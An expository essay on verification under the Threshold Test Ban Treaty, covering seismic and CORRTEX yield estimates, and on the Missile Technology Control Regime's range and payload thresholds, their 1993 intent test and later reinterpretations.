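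In Nevada the same explosion would have a magnitude of only 5.742, so the correction at this yield is 0.384. Subtracting it from the Soviet magnitude brings the estimate back to 150 kilotons. The Soviet waves are about 2.4 times as high as those in Nevada, but without the correction the estimate would be 2.8 times the true yield, because wave height rises more slowly than yield.

American officials had seen this happen with one of their own bombs. In 1965 the United States exploded LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits P waves well. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

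The American government knew the yield of LONGSHOT but had no Soviet test of known yield to compare it with, so seismologists estimated the correction indirectly. They used surface waves to compare the sizes of American and Soviet tests more fairly, because these waves travel near the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. For a given strength of surface wave, Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than Nevada tests. Measurements of heat flow and of the speed of seismic waves under the western United States also supported the explanation that hot rock weakened the P waves from Nevada tests.

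### Why a factor of two was not a licence to cheat

Even with the right correction, some random error remains. When the two leaders signed the treaty in 1974, American officials considered their estimates accurate to within a "factor of two". If the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates should lie between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half between 118 and 190.

The Reagan administration described this range misleadingly. Robert Barker, who led its delegation to the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. The 95% is the probability that the yield falls somewhere within that range. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that every explosion would measure that low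 is about one in 1,600 for two such explosions and one in 64,000 for three.

These odds overstate the risk to a cheat in one respect. An explosion can measure somewhat above 150 kilotons without drawing an accusation, because even a test at the limit will sometimes measure above it. The same study suggests that only a measurement of about 180 to 190 would show a likely violation. By that standard, a 300-kiloton test would escape about one time in ten, and three in a row would all escape about one time in a thousand. A 200-kiloton test would escape about 44% of the time, but five in a row would all escape less than 2% of the time. A government might therefore get away with a single small excess, but not with a programme of large ones. It also couldn't predict whether the error would help it, since a 300-kiloton test could just as easily measure 450.

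Systematic error is more dangerous because it affects every test in the same direction. If American analysts had subtracted too large a correction and the Soviet government had known this, it could have repeatedly tested above the limit. The remedy was to calibrate the site by measuring explosions whose yields the analysts knew from another method.

Random error has a different remedy, which is to combine methods. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the factor for their average is:

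F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With K = 2, the uncertainty factor is 2.0 for one method, about 1.6 for two and about 1.5 for three. Seismologists could measure three suitable kinds of wave: P waves, the slower surface waves, and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's upper crust. In Nevada the factors for the separate methods were 1.45, 2.13 and 1.74, and a weighted average of all three reduced the factor to 1.33. Combining methods does not reduce an error that they all share.

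### One or two slight breaches a year

The negotiators also recognized that a bomb's own designers can't predict its yield exactly. Under an understanding sent to the Senate with the treaty in 1976, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them.

American officials called the allowance for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year the "whoops" clause. It let both sides test close to 150 kilotons without risking the treaty over an accident, but it set no figure for "slight" and offered no way to prove what yield a designer had intended. A government could therefore have used the allowance for deliberate breaches. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that negotiators should avoid setting a limit just below a yield at which particularly valuable tests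 become possible, so that a small breach gains little, whether or not it is an accident.

### The charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests.

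With the formulas above, using half the correction would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like about 250 kilotons. The official estimates would have differed somewhat because the government used other constants. The government also increased the correction several times over the following decade, so the 1977 choice alone can't explain all the later accusations.

The most formal of these came from President Reagan, who told Congress in a March 1987 report that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Neither country had ratified it, but international law still required both to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

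The charge was made because several Soviet tests had much larger P-wave magnitudes than 150-kiloton tests in Nevada, and because the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly about two years after the signing. Whether the larger magnitudes suggest a violation depends almost entirely on the bias correction. With the Nevada formula, lowering the correction by 0.1 raises every yield estimate by about 31%.

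The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35, which made the P waves agree with the surface waves. With that correction, the P-wave yields of the six largest Kazakh explosions from 1976 to 1986 ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves, where they had the data, reduced the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. With a correction of 0.25, the P-wave average would have been about 200.

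The growth in Soviet tests also had innocent explanations. The Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, to Kazakhstan. The Kazakh tests had also followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that a government hiding illegal tests would hardly have invited American scientists to calibrate the site, since better calibration would also expose past violations.

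It found that the best yield estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might be above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit. They should expect this if both countries tested up to 150 kilotons and no further, because about half of the measurements of tests at the limit will come out too high.

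Van der Vink directed this study before writing with Paine, a test-ban advocate at the Natural Resources Defense Council, so the two works are not independent. But the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no obvious reason to favour a test ban, reached the same conclusion. Its head of treaty verification, Milo Nordyke, told senators in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

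### The administration's reasons

The Reagan administration had a better case for distrusting the measurements than for alleging violations. In an August 1986 policy statement, it called a complete test ban a long-term objective, to follow deep arms reductions and "substantially improved verification capabilities". The administration said that the United States would need to test until then because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

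Barker gave a military reason for wanting more accuracy. Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, and most of those on intercontinental missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons. A test of 300 to 450 kilotons would therefore be close to a full-scale trial, and he argued that it could "no longer be dismissed as having little military significance". The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought an occasional undetected excess would gain the Soviet Union little.

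Officials also objected that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. Under the treaty's original protocol, ratification would have required each side to hand over geological information and the yields of two tests from each distinct part of its test sites. The United States was thus refusing to ratify because it couldn't measure yields well enough, even though ratification would have provided data it needed to improve its measurements. But the protocol gave neither side a way to confirm the other's figures, and many experts doubted the value of data from a country suspected of cheating.

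These are respectable arguments for better monitoring, but none of them shows that the Soviet Union had cheated. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States couldn't yet verify compliance "beyond reasonable doubt", and that "that is why we say" violations were likely. He was treating an inability to rule out cheating as evidence of it. The finding of likely violations may also have drawn on secret non-seismic evidence, but a Defense Intelligence Agency panel had concluded that seismic data were the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields.

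Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They quote a Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote soon after leaving office in 1988 that some in the government hoped for such a delay. In 1987, the White House had also rejected a congressional plan for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while its witnesses complained about the lack of Soviet data. This is good evidence that some officials welcomed delay, although others may have sincerely distrusted the estimates.

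In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations "likely". Its first report on Soviet compliance said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

### Measuring the shock wave on site

The Reagan administration's preferred solution was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, which shorts out where the wave reaches it. Instruments on the surface record how fast the unbroken length shrinks, which gives the radius of the shock wave over time. A larger explosion produces a faster wave, so these measurements can be used to estimate the yield.

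Analysts fit the measurements to a formula based on earlier American tests:

R = 6.29 × q^(1/3) × (t / q^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and q is again the yield in kilotons. After one millisecond, R is about 15 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion and about 17 metres for a 300-kiloton explosion. Doubling the yield moves the shock wave only 13% farther, so a small error in distance causes a large error in the yield estimate. An error of one metre in the position of the cable, in a hole hundreds of metres deep, changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

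The yield estimate also depends on which data analysts use. For Piledriver, an American test in granite with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, measurements from a 4.5-millisecond period gave an average of 110 kilotons, and a narrower selection gave 60. Analysts choose the period based on experience with similar rock, and they might not have that experience for a foreign site. The bomb's container can also distort the shock wave. Van der Vink and Paine report that placing the device at one end of its container can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

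*Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* agreed with the administration's basic point that remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough to verify compliance. The table compares the accuracy of the various methods for explosions above 50 kilotons, using figures from the Office of Technology Assessment. The last column is calculated from the factors.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton test |
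|---|---|---|
| Seismic estimates as the US government described them | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Three seismic methods combined, without calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94 to 240, using 1.6 |
| Three seismic methods combined, with calibration | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, as the US government predicted for Soviet sites | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Chemical analysis of radioactive debris | 1.1 | 136 to 165 |

CORRTEX was therefore much better than existing practice, but no better than seismology could become. Both methods infer yield from the motion of the rock, although the administration called CORRTEX a direct measurement. The study recommended using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the seismic methods, after which the American staff could leave. Routine use would have put foreign staff at a test site for about ten weeks before each explosion, where they might learn something about the weapon.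 CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because it needs a hole drilled before the explosion.

Administration witnesses called the study "flawed" at a congressional hearing in June 1988. The committee asked for their technical evidence, received none, and published the transcript with a rebuke from its chairman.

The standard for adequate verification had meanwhile become stricter. In 1974 it required yield estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two, with 90% confidence. By the late 1980s it required a factor of 1.3 with 95% confidence, which was also the figure claimed for CORRTEX. Smaller warheads might have justified a stricter standard, but not one that matched a particular instrument so closely.

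### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try out the methods at each other's test sites. In 1988, several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch Americans use CORRTEX to measure the yield of a U.S. explosion code-named Kearsarge.

The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS replied, in an article headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", that Soviet seismic stations had put the yield at 140 kilotons, as planned. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the test was clearly below the limit.

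CORRTEX's readings were 11% to 16% above 140 kilotons, well within the 30% margin of error its supporters claimed. But if American seismologists had measured a Soviet test at 163 kilotons, that test could have joined the list of suspected violations. The United States could dismiss the high reading of its own test as ordinary error because it knew what it had exploded, but it had been slow to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

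The experiment also included a Soviet test and provided the calibration seismologists had wanted. Stead, Hartse and colleagues, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, name the experiment as the most notable source of the corrections for individual test sites. In June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect, the two governments had exchanged the data promised in the original protocol.

A Soviet journal provided further evidence by publishing the yields of many past tests. Ringdal (1989) compared four of them with recordings made in Norway and found that P-wave magnitudes scattered much more widely than Lg waves. Two of the explosions, in different parts of the same Soviet test area, differed in bias by 0.13 magnitude units, or about 40% in yield on the Nevada formula. A single correction for a whole test site was therefore never fully accurate. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Lg estimates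 for all four explosions fell within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but the results suggest that seismologists could have reached the accuracy of CORRTEX from outside the country.

### Peaceful explosions and the 1990 protocol

The idea of measuring shock waves on foreign soil predated the dispute over CORRTEX, appearing in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, the 1976 companion treaty on engineering explosions. Engineers sometimes set off several charges at once, so the treaty allowed a group to total up to 1,500 kilotons if no single explosion exceeded 150. Distant seismic stations might not be able to separate the charges, so for groups totaling more than 150 kilotons, the treaty allowed observers from the other side to measure the individual yields on site.

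The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions to dig canals, create storage caverns for gas and oil, and fracture rock around oil wells. The United States held its last such explosion in 1973, and the Soviet programme stopped in 1988 because of environmental concerns. Critics thought the companion treaty did more harm than good by giving respectability to a category that India had used to describe its first nuclear test in 1974.

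The 1990 protocol to the weapons treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1974) settled the dispute over whether to measure yield with seismology or CORRTEX by allowing both. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site, use designated seismic stations, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, its inspectors could collect rock samples, but above 50 kilotons it had to choose between this inspection and the shock-wave measurement.

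These triggers depended on the planned yield, which the inspected country itself declared. A government could have declared 34 kilotons and exploded 200, but distant seismic stations would have detected a discrepancy that large. The protocol also guaranteed some measurements even if neither country declared a large test. In each of the first five years, a country that held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons had to let the other measure two of its largest tests. After that, the minimum fell to one a year.

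Other rules dealt with ways to confuse the instruments. Explosions set off within a tenth of a second of each other, inside a circle two kilometres across, counted as one test, and their yields were added together. A bomb in a large underground cavity sends out a much weaker seismic signal, so a test above 35 kilotons in a cavity of more than 20,000 cubic metres needed special agreement. If a test had an unusual layout that might distort the shock wave, the other side could demand a "reference test" with a standard layout for comparison. Every nuclear explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, whatever its stated purpose.

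The Senate approved both treaties in September 1990, by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The measurement rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force that December. But the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

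### What the limit achieved

The treaty ended the larger tests that both countries had often held in the 1960s. The best evidence indicates that each kept to about 150 kilotons from 1976 onward, despite the accusations. Both continued to test and develop new weapons below the limit.

Its effects on monitoring were larger. The National Research Council credits the treaty with driving the research that eventually made accurate yield estimates possible. The treaty was also the first time the two countries had agreed to share data from their testing programmes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*.

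Some of the progress came from outside government. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. In 1988 American universities and the US Geological Survey started a programme that planned about 20 stations across Soviet territory. These stations could also help detect small secret tests, so they were useful for monitoring a complete ban.

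It is harder to judge whether the limit brought such a ban closer. President Carter had withdrawn both treaties from the Senate because he feared a ratification fight would endanger negotiations for a complete ban. Reagan and Bush then insisted on settling how to verify the 150-kiloton limit before discussing anything stricter. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that this set the test-ban movement back by most of a decade. The delay might have happened anyway, since both administrations wanted to keep testing, but the unratified limit and the dispute over measuring yields gave them a convenient reason for it.

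## The missile range and payload rule, and its 1993 extension

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply its range and payload limits to goods that their own companies want to sell, so they can decide before anything leaves the country, whereas the parties to the nuclear test limit had to measure tests that a rival had already carried out. But the danger of a missile also depends on what the buyer will put on it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the members began to judge this as well as applying the numerical limits.

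### Two categories of goods

The regime's control list, called the annex, has 20 numbered items, and the first two make up Category I. Item 1 covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Item 2 covers their major parts, such as rocket stages, large engines, the re-entry vehicles that protect a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and the mechanisms that arm and detonate it. Guidance sets are included if they could land half of a batch of missiles within 10 kilometres of a target 300 kilometres away, a standard loose enough to cover even crude guidance. A larger system that contains a Category I part also becomes Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the part, so a seller can't avoid the rules by building a controlled engine into something else.

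In 1993, US State Department spokesman Richard Boucher explained that a "strong presumption of denial" for these goods meant that the countries involved "plan on denying those exports" (Dybvik, *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles*, 1993). The U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) allow exceptions only "on rare occasions". For an exception, the buyer's government must give binding assurances about how it will use the goods, and the exporting government must take responsibility for making sure they are used that way.

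The ban on exporting factories for Category I goods is absolute "until further notice". Speier explains that it makes no sense for a nonproliferation regime to create new suppliers. But the ban's exact scope is unclear. Speier describes it as also covering complete production technology, while the guidelines mention only facilities. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview from an American nonproliferation organisation, records that in 2009, 22 years after banning the export of "production facilities", the members agreed to clarify what the term meant.

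Category II is mostly goods with other uses, including fuels, heat-resistant materials, gyroscopes and test equipment. Governments review each application separately, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would contribute to a weapon, and what the buyer says it is for. The guidelines don't specify how much weight each factor gets. If an item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must promise not to modify, copy or resell it without permission.

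### How a lighter warhead moves a missile into Category I

The MTCR's annex of July 1994 did not define range or payload, but its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines both. Payload is everything a missile carries that it does not use to keep flying, including the warhead, its arming mechanism and any decoys. Range is the farthest the system could travel when fully fuelled, on its best trajectory and in still air. Governments ignore outside restrictions such as the reach of a radio link, and for uncrewed aircraft they count a one-way trip. A reconnaissance drone's official range is therefore about twice the distance it could fly to take photographs and still return.

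Governments must also take account of the ability to "trade off" range and payload. China and the United States argued over this in 1991. Ozga reports that a Chinese sales brochure described the M-11 missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 180 miles (290 kilometres), which China argued put it outside the regime's limits. The United States answered that the missile would fly farther with a lighter payload.

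Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, gives formulas that show how much farther. Suppose that a missile has the M-11's advertised performance but the weight and engine of the Soviet Scud-B. (The M-11 is a different design, so the result is only an illustration.) Without a payload it weighs 4,900 kilograms, of which 3,700 are fuel, and the exhaust leaves its engine at 2,354 metres per second. The speed it needs when the fuel runs out is:

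v = √(g × (R − 2h))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, R is the range in metres, and h is the missile's height when the engine stops, about 30,000 metres for a Scud-B. For a range of 290 kilometres, v is about 1,502 metres per second.

The engine has to supply more speed than this, because gravity and air resistance slow the missile during its climb. Without them, it would gain:

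Δv = u × ln(M₀ / M₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, M₀ is the missile's mass at launch and M₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. With the 800-kilogram payload, Δv is 2,354 × ln(5,700 / 2,000), or about 2,466 metres per second. The missile therefore loses about 964 metres per second to gravity and air. Fetter treats this loss as nearly the same for different payloads.

With a 500-kilogram warhead, Δv rises to 2,354 × ln(5,400 / 1,700), or about 2,721 metres per second. Subtracting 964 leaves 1,757, which gives a range of about 375 kilometres by the first formula. So the missile belongs in Category I, though its engine and fuel are the same. It would reach 300 kilometres with a payload of about 760 kilograms, only 40 kilograms less than advertised.

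Fetter warns that making a large change to a missile's payload is not simple. The change moves the missile's centre of mass, which can make it unstable, and a lighter missile accelerates faster and heats up more on re-entry. A determined buyer can overcome these problems. *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, a 1993 study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reports that Iraq extended the range of its Scud-Bs from 300 kilometres to about 600 so that they could reach Tehran. An official who applies the numerical test therefore has to consider both the manufacturer's stated figures and how the buyer's engineers could modify the missile.

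### Why the members did not lower the numbers

The chemical and biological warhead designs that inspectors found in Iraq showed how much a 500-kilogram threshold could miss. According to OTA, tens of kilograms of a biological agent, spread over a city in the best way, could theoretically cause as many casualties as a nuclear weapon. A missile with a fifth of the threshold payload could carry that much, and the original rules did not list such a missile at all. (A ceiling on AI training compute would have a similar gap if a model below it turned out to be dangerous.)

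The simplest remedy would have been a lower threshold. At a meeting in Washington in November 1991, the members discussed extending the rules to all weapons of mass destruction. Ozga reports that they rejected a lower range limit and that some of them already thought the rules too restrictive. Boucher later noted that virtually every rocket or uncrewed aircraft can carry some type of weapon of mass destruction, and that many countries make and export them. The regime's own members regularly sold small missiles to non-members. A limit low enough to cover any missile that could carry a biological warhead would have blocked much of this trade.

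A technical meeting in Rome in April 1992 drew up criteria, which became known as the "intent test", for judging whether a buyer planned peaceful uses or a weapons programme. The members agreed to the extension in Oslo that summer and adopted new guidelines on 7 January 1993.

The members made three changes. They broadened the regime's stated purpose, which had been to limit nuclear proliferation, to cover chemical and biological weapons as well. Governments would by default refuse to export any missile or annex item that they judged the buyer intended to use to deliver such weapons. The members also added Item 19, which covered complete systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload. They had approved this item in 1991 but did not apply it until July 1993.

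| Export | Rule of 1987 | Rule after the 1993 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory for Category I goods | Banned | Banned |
| Missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| Missile with a range of 300 km or more but a smaller payload | Not listed | Case-by-case review; presumption of denial if intended for weapons of mass destruction |
| Missile with a range under 300 km | Not listed | Presumption of denial if intended for weapons of mass destruction |
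| Category II materials and parts | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review; presumption of denial if intended for weapons of mass destruction |

Item 19 was easy to mistake for a near-ban, and even OTA, a specialist office, did so. It wrote that the members had agreed to a "strong presumption to deny" all missiles with a range of 300 kilometres, regardless of payload. But the annex puts Item 19 in Category II, so a government only has to review these sales unless it suspects the buyer's purpose.

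The members have since adopted a limit that suits biological and chemical weapons better than one on weight or range. The 2024 annex lists uncrewed aircraft that can spray more than 20 litres of an aerosol, whatever their range or payload, if they can navigate by themselves or fly beyond their operator's sight. The rule also covers some crop-dusting drones, but as Category II goods, whose export governments can approve after a review.

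### Judging the buyer as well as the missile

Two governments with the same blueprints should usually agree about what a missile can do, but they may disagree about what a buyer intends because they have different intelligence and relations with the buyer. The guidelines require a judgement based on "all available, persuasive information". Each government makes that judgement for itself, so one that wants the sale can decide that the information is unpersuasive.

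Boucher's announcement used two wordings for the new rule, one much stricter than the other. He first said it covered missiles that governments "judged to be intended" for weapons of mass destruction, which is the standard in the guidelines. He then said it covered missiles that "might be intended" for them, a description that fits almost any missile.

Governments can sometimes infer intent from a missile's physical characteristics. In 1997, Speier discussed Israeli reports that Russia was helping Iran build missiles with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. He argued that these missiles were too inaccurate to be effective except with weapons of mass destruction. Governments cannot draw this inference from a small, accurate missile, but the members added the intent test specifically for small missiles.

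A year after the change, Ozga listed the regime's weaknesses, including vague guidelines, inconsistent application and the lack of a collective response to violations. Ozga wanted a binding agreement with rules that left little room for interpretation. NTI also finds that members apply the rules somewhat differently. Some of this inconsistency is older than the intent test, since each government had always made its own decisions, but a test of intent gives them more to disagree about.

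The American government thought the change closed a gap that the Gulf War had exposed. Speier ranked the rule on intentions among the regime's three key rules, alongside the rule on capability and the ban on exporting factories. In this view, the capability rule stops powerful missiles without proof of a bad purpose, and the intentions rule also stops weaker ones when there is evidence of such a purpose.

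Spector defends the regime's record more broadly. In 2018 he counted only ten states with both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles. He also listed programmes that governments had abandoned under pressure, including a joint missile project between Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. He acknowledges that changes of leadership and the end of the Cold War helped, but argues that an agreed standard let diplomats take advantage of these changes.

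Most of Spector's cases involve missiles above the original thresholds, so they are evidence for the numerical test but not much evidence about the intent test. One case is also doubtful. Spector credits the regime with China's decision in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan, but Ozga records that in December of that year the State Department was investigating reports that China had delivered 24.

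It is hard to count the small missiles that governments refused to sell because of the intent test, especially because the members keep their discussions confidential. Officials in Washington expected the test to have a "tangible impact" on American arms exports but little effect on trade in goods with civilian uses. The change was probably still worthwhile, because the members kept the numerical test intact. The new judgement of intent could therefore tighten the rules for a suspect buyer but not loosen them for a trusted one. The members later extended the approach to goods outside the annex. Under the current MTCR guidelines, an exporter needs a licence for any unlisted item if its government warns that the item may be for a missile or drone that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

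### Piloted aircraft and space launchers

The 1993 amendments made the exemption for piloted aircraft harder to justify because they extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons, which aircraft can often deliver better than missiles can. According to OTA, combat aircraft in the countries of concern typically carried 2,000 to 4,000 kilograms, while missiles tended to carry 500 to 1,000. Aircraft are also better than ballistic missiles at spreading such agents over a wide area.

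There were practical reasons to keep the exemption for piloted aircraft. Every country that OTA suspected of having or wanting weapons of mass destruction already had suitable military aircraft, and governments around the world accept such aircraft as a normal part of a country's defences. Missiles are generally cheaper than advanced aircraft and harder to shoot down. The exemption no longer applies once an aircraft is converted to fly without a pilot, and the 2024 annex puts software for that conversion in Category I if the resulting drone meets the two thresholds.

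Space launchers caused more trouble. The guidelines are "not designed to impede national space programs" as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but almost any rocket that can reach orbit could. Israel's first satellite, launched in 1988, weighed only 156 kilograms, yet by Fetter's formulas the same rocket could carry well over the 500-kilogram threshold a distance of 3,000 kilometres. A missile needs less than 5 kilometres per second to travel that far. Fetter calculates that the rocket had to reach about 8.3 kilometres per second to put the satellite in orbit, and a little more because it flew west, against the Earth's rotation.

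India and Russia tested the exception in 1992, when the Russian space company Glavkosmos was selling rocket engines to India's space agency. Both countries said the engines had no military use and called for an international inspection to confirm that the sale followed the rules. Ozga reports that the United States did not respond to the proposal, though it sent its own team to Russia. In May the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations. The head of the Indian agency called the guidelines arbitrary and ill-defined, and objected that the two thresholds would cover India's satellite launchers.

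India was right about the effect of the thresholds, but the drafters had intended it. Category I goods face a presumption of denial even when the buyer's purpose is peaceful. The 1993 rules made a buyer's bad intentions grounds for blocking the sale of a small missile, but they kept the presumption against selling large rockets for any purpose. That presumption protects against buyers who lie or change their minds, but it also restricts honest space programmes.

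The dispute ended in a bargain in July 1993. According to Speier, Russia agreed to stop transferring the engine technology, limit its sales of the engines and follow the regime's rules. In return, it received a place in the space station project and permission to launch satellites with American parts. The transfers reportedly continued for another six weeks, until they were 60% to 80% complete. The United States also made its support for South Africa's membership conditional on South Africa ending launcher programmes that it could have converted to military use. India joined in 2016 without having to give up its own launcher programmes.

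## How the missile thresholds were worked around and reinterpreted

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have kept its main thresholds of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range since 1987, but they now restrict less than before. Manufacturers offered missiles that fell just below the thresholds, and governments calculated range in the way that suited a sale. South Korea negotiated higher and higher limits for its own missiles, and the United States decided that the strictest rule no longer applied to most large drones.

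### Missiles sold at 290 kilometres

When a threshold is published, manufacturers know how capable a missile they can sell without breaking the rule. China advertised the M-11 at 290 kilometres. India and Russia advertised the same range for the BrahMos, a cruise missile they developed together and that India has exported to the Philippines. Russia already belonged to the regime and India did not, so Russia had a reason to keep the missile below the limit. After India joined in 2016, it tested versions that flew more than 400 kilometres, which suggests the rule had set the original range.

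A limit can still hold down capability even if everyone builds up to it, as navies did with 10,000-ton cruisers. A missile that flies 290 kilometres covers only about half the area that a 400-kilometre missile does. The M-11 was more troubling, because a buyer could have exceeded the limit just by fitting a lighter warhead.

A jet-powered cruise missile's range also depends on its altitude, because thinner air causes less drag. France and Britain relied on this difference when they sold the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow missile. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. The United States calculated the range at altitude, got more than 400, and considered the sale a violation.

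Both figures could have been correct. The sea-level figure reflects how an air force would probably use the missile, since flying low helps it avoid radar. But the regime's founders wanted to limit what a buyer could do, and a buyer attacking a poorly defended city could fly the missile high. The members standardised the calculation in 2002, after the sale. The annex now defines range as the farthest a system can travel, which supports the American method.

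### South Korea's rising limit

The regime's thresholds apply to exports, but the United States also bargained with South Korea over the missiles South Korea built for itself. In 1979 South Korea agreed to develop only missiles with ranges below 180 kilometres. In 2001 the United States accepted ranges of up to 300 kilometres so that South Korea would join the regime. In October 2012 the two governments raised the limit to 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, which let South Korea reach every part of North Korea. They dropped the payload limit in 2017 and ended the bilateral guidelines in May 2021. Most of these figures come from the Arms Control Association.

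Spector counts the 2001 agreement among the regime's successes because it kept the range of South Korea's missiles below 300 kilometres. But the agreement also raised the previous limit by two-thirds, so it was a success only if South Korea would otherwise have built longer-range missiles, which is plausible but hard to prove. The new limit lasted only 11 years. It had the same weakness as the naval limits that bound Britain but not France, because North Korea had accepted no limit and kept improving its missiles.

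### Large drones and the presumption of denial

By the 2010s, armies were using large drones mainly for surveillance and for strikes with conventional weapons, and some of these drones exceeded both thresholds. In 2017, the United States began asking the other members to relax the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

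The United States then made a formal proposal in March 2018. Ford explains that it would have moved drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour into Category II, while keeping cruise missiles in Category I. American diplomats discussed it at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the members, and revised it repeatedly. But any change needed the consent of all 35 members, and some withheld it.

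On 24 July 2020, the Trump White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat these slower drones as Category II. They included the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

Ford argued that the new policy followed the guidelines, because a "strong presumption" of denial is not a prohibition. He compared it to the presumption of innocence, which a court can overturn with evidence. The comparison is only partly convincing. A court hears evidence against one defendant, whereas the policy set the presumption aside for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. The guidelines allow Category I exports on "rare occasions", which more naturally means individual sales. But they leave each decision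 to the exporting government, and the United States still reviewed every sale.

Ford also criticised rules based on "fixed technological parameters" more generally, which he said time can undermine however wise they were at first. He contrasted them with the State Department's work on cyberspace, which tried to define irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than by the tools used. A rule about effects stays useful for longer, but to apply it officials must make judgements like those the missile regime's members have had to make about a buyer's intentions since 1993.

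The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian and dual-use goods, put the policy into regulation the following January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) left the two thresholds in place and changed only how officials judged applications. It kept the presumption of denial for any drone intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The bureau expected only about 20 more applications a year, because few American commercial drones were that capable.

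President Biden kept the 2020 policy, and both his administration and Trump's second one relaxed other controls.

| Date | Goods | Change in American policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Category I drones slower than 800 km/h | Case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial |
| January 2025 | Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for certain partners | More flexible case-by-case review |
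| September 2025 | Drones, including the Reaper | Review similar to that for piloted fighter aircraft |
| January 2026 | Long-range and crop-spraying civil drones that cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km | No individual licence needed for exports to certain allies and partners |
| August 2026 | Military drones below the same line | Eligible for the same exemption, with extra conditions |

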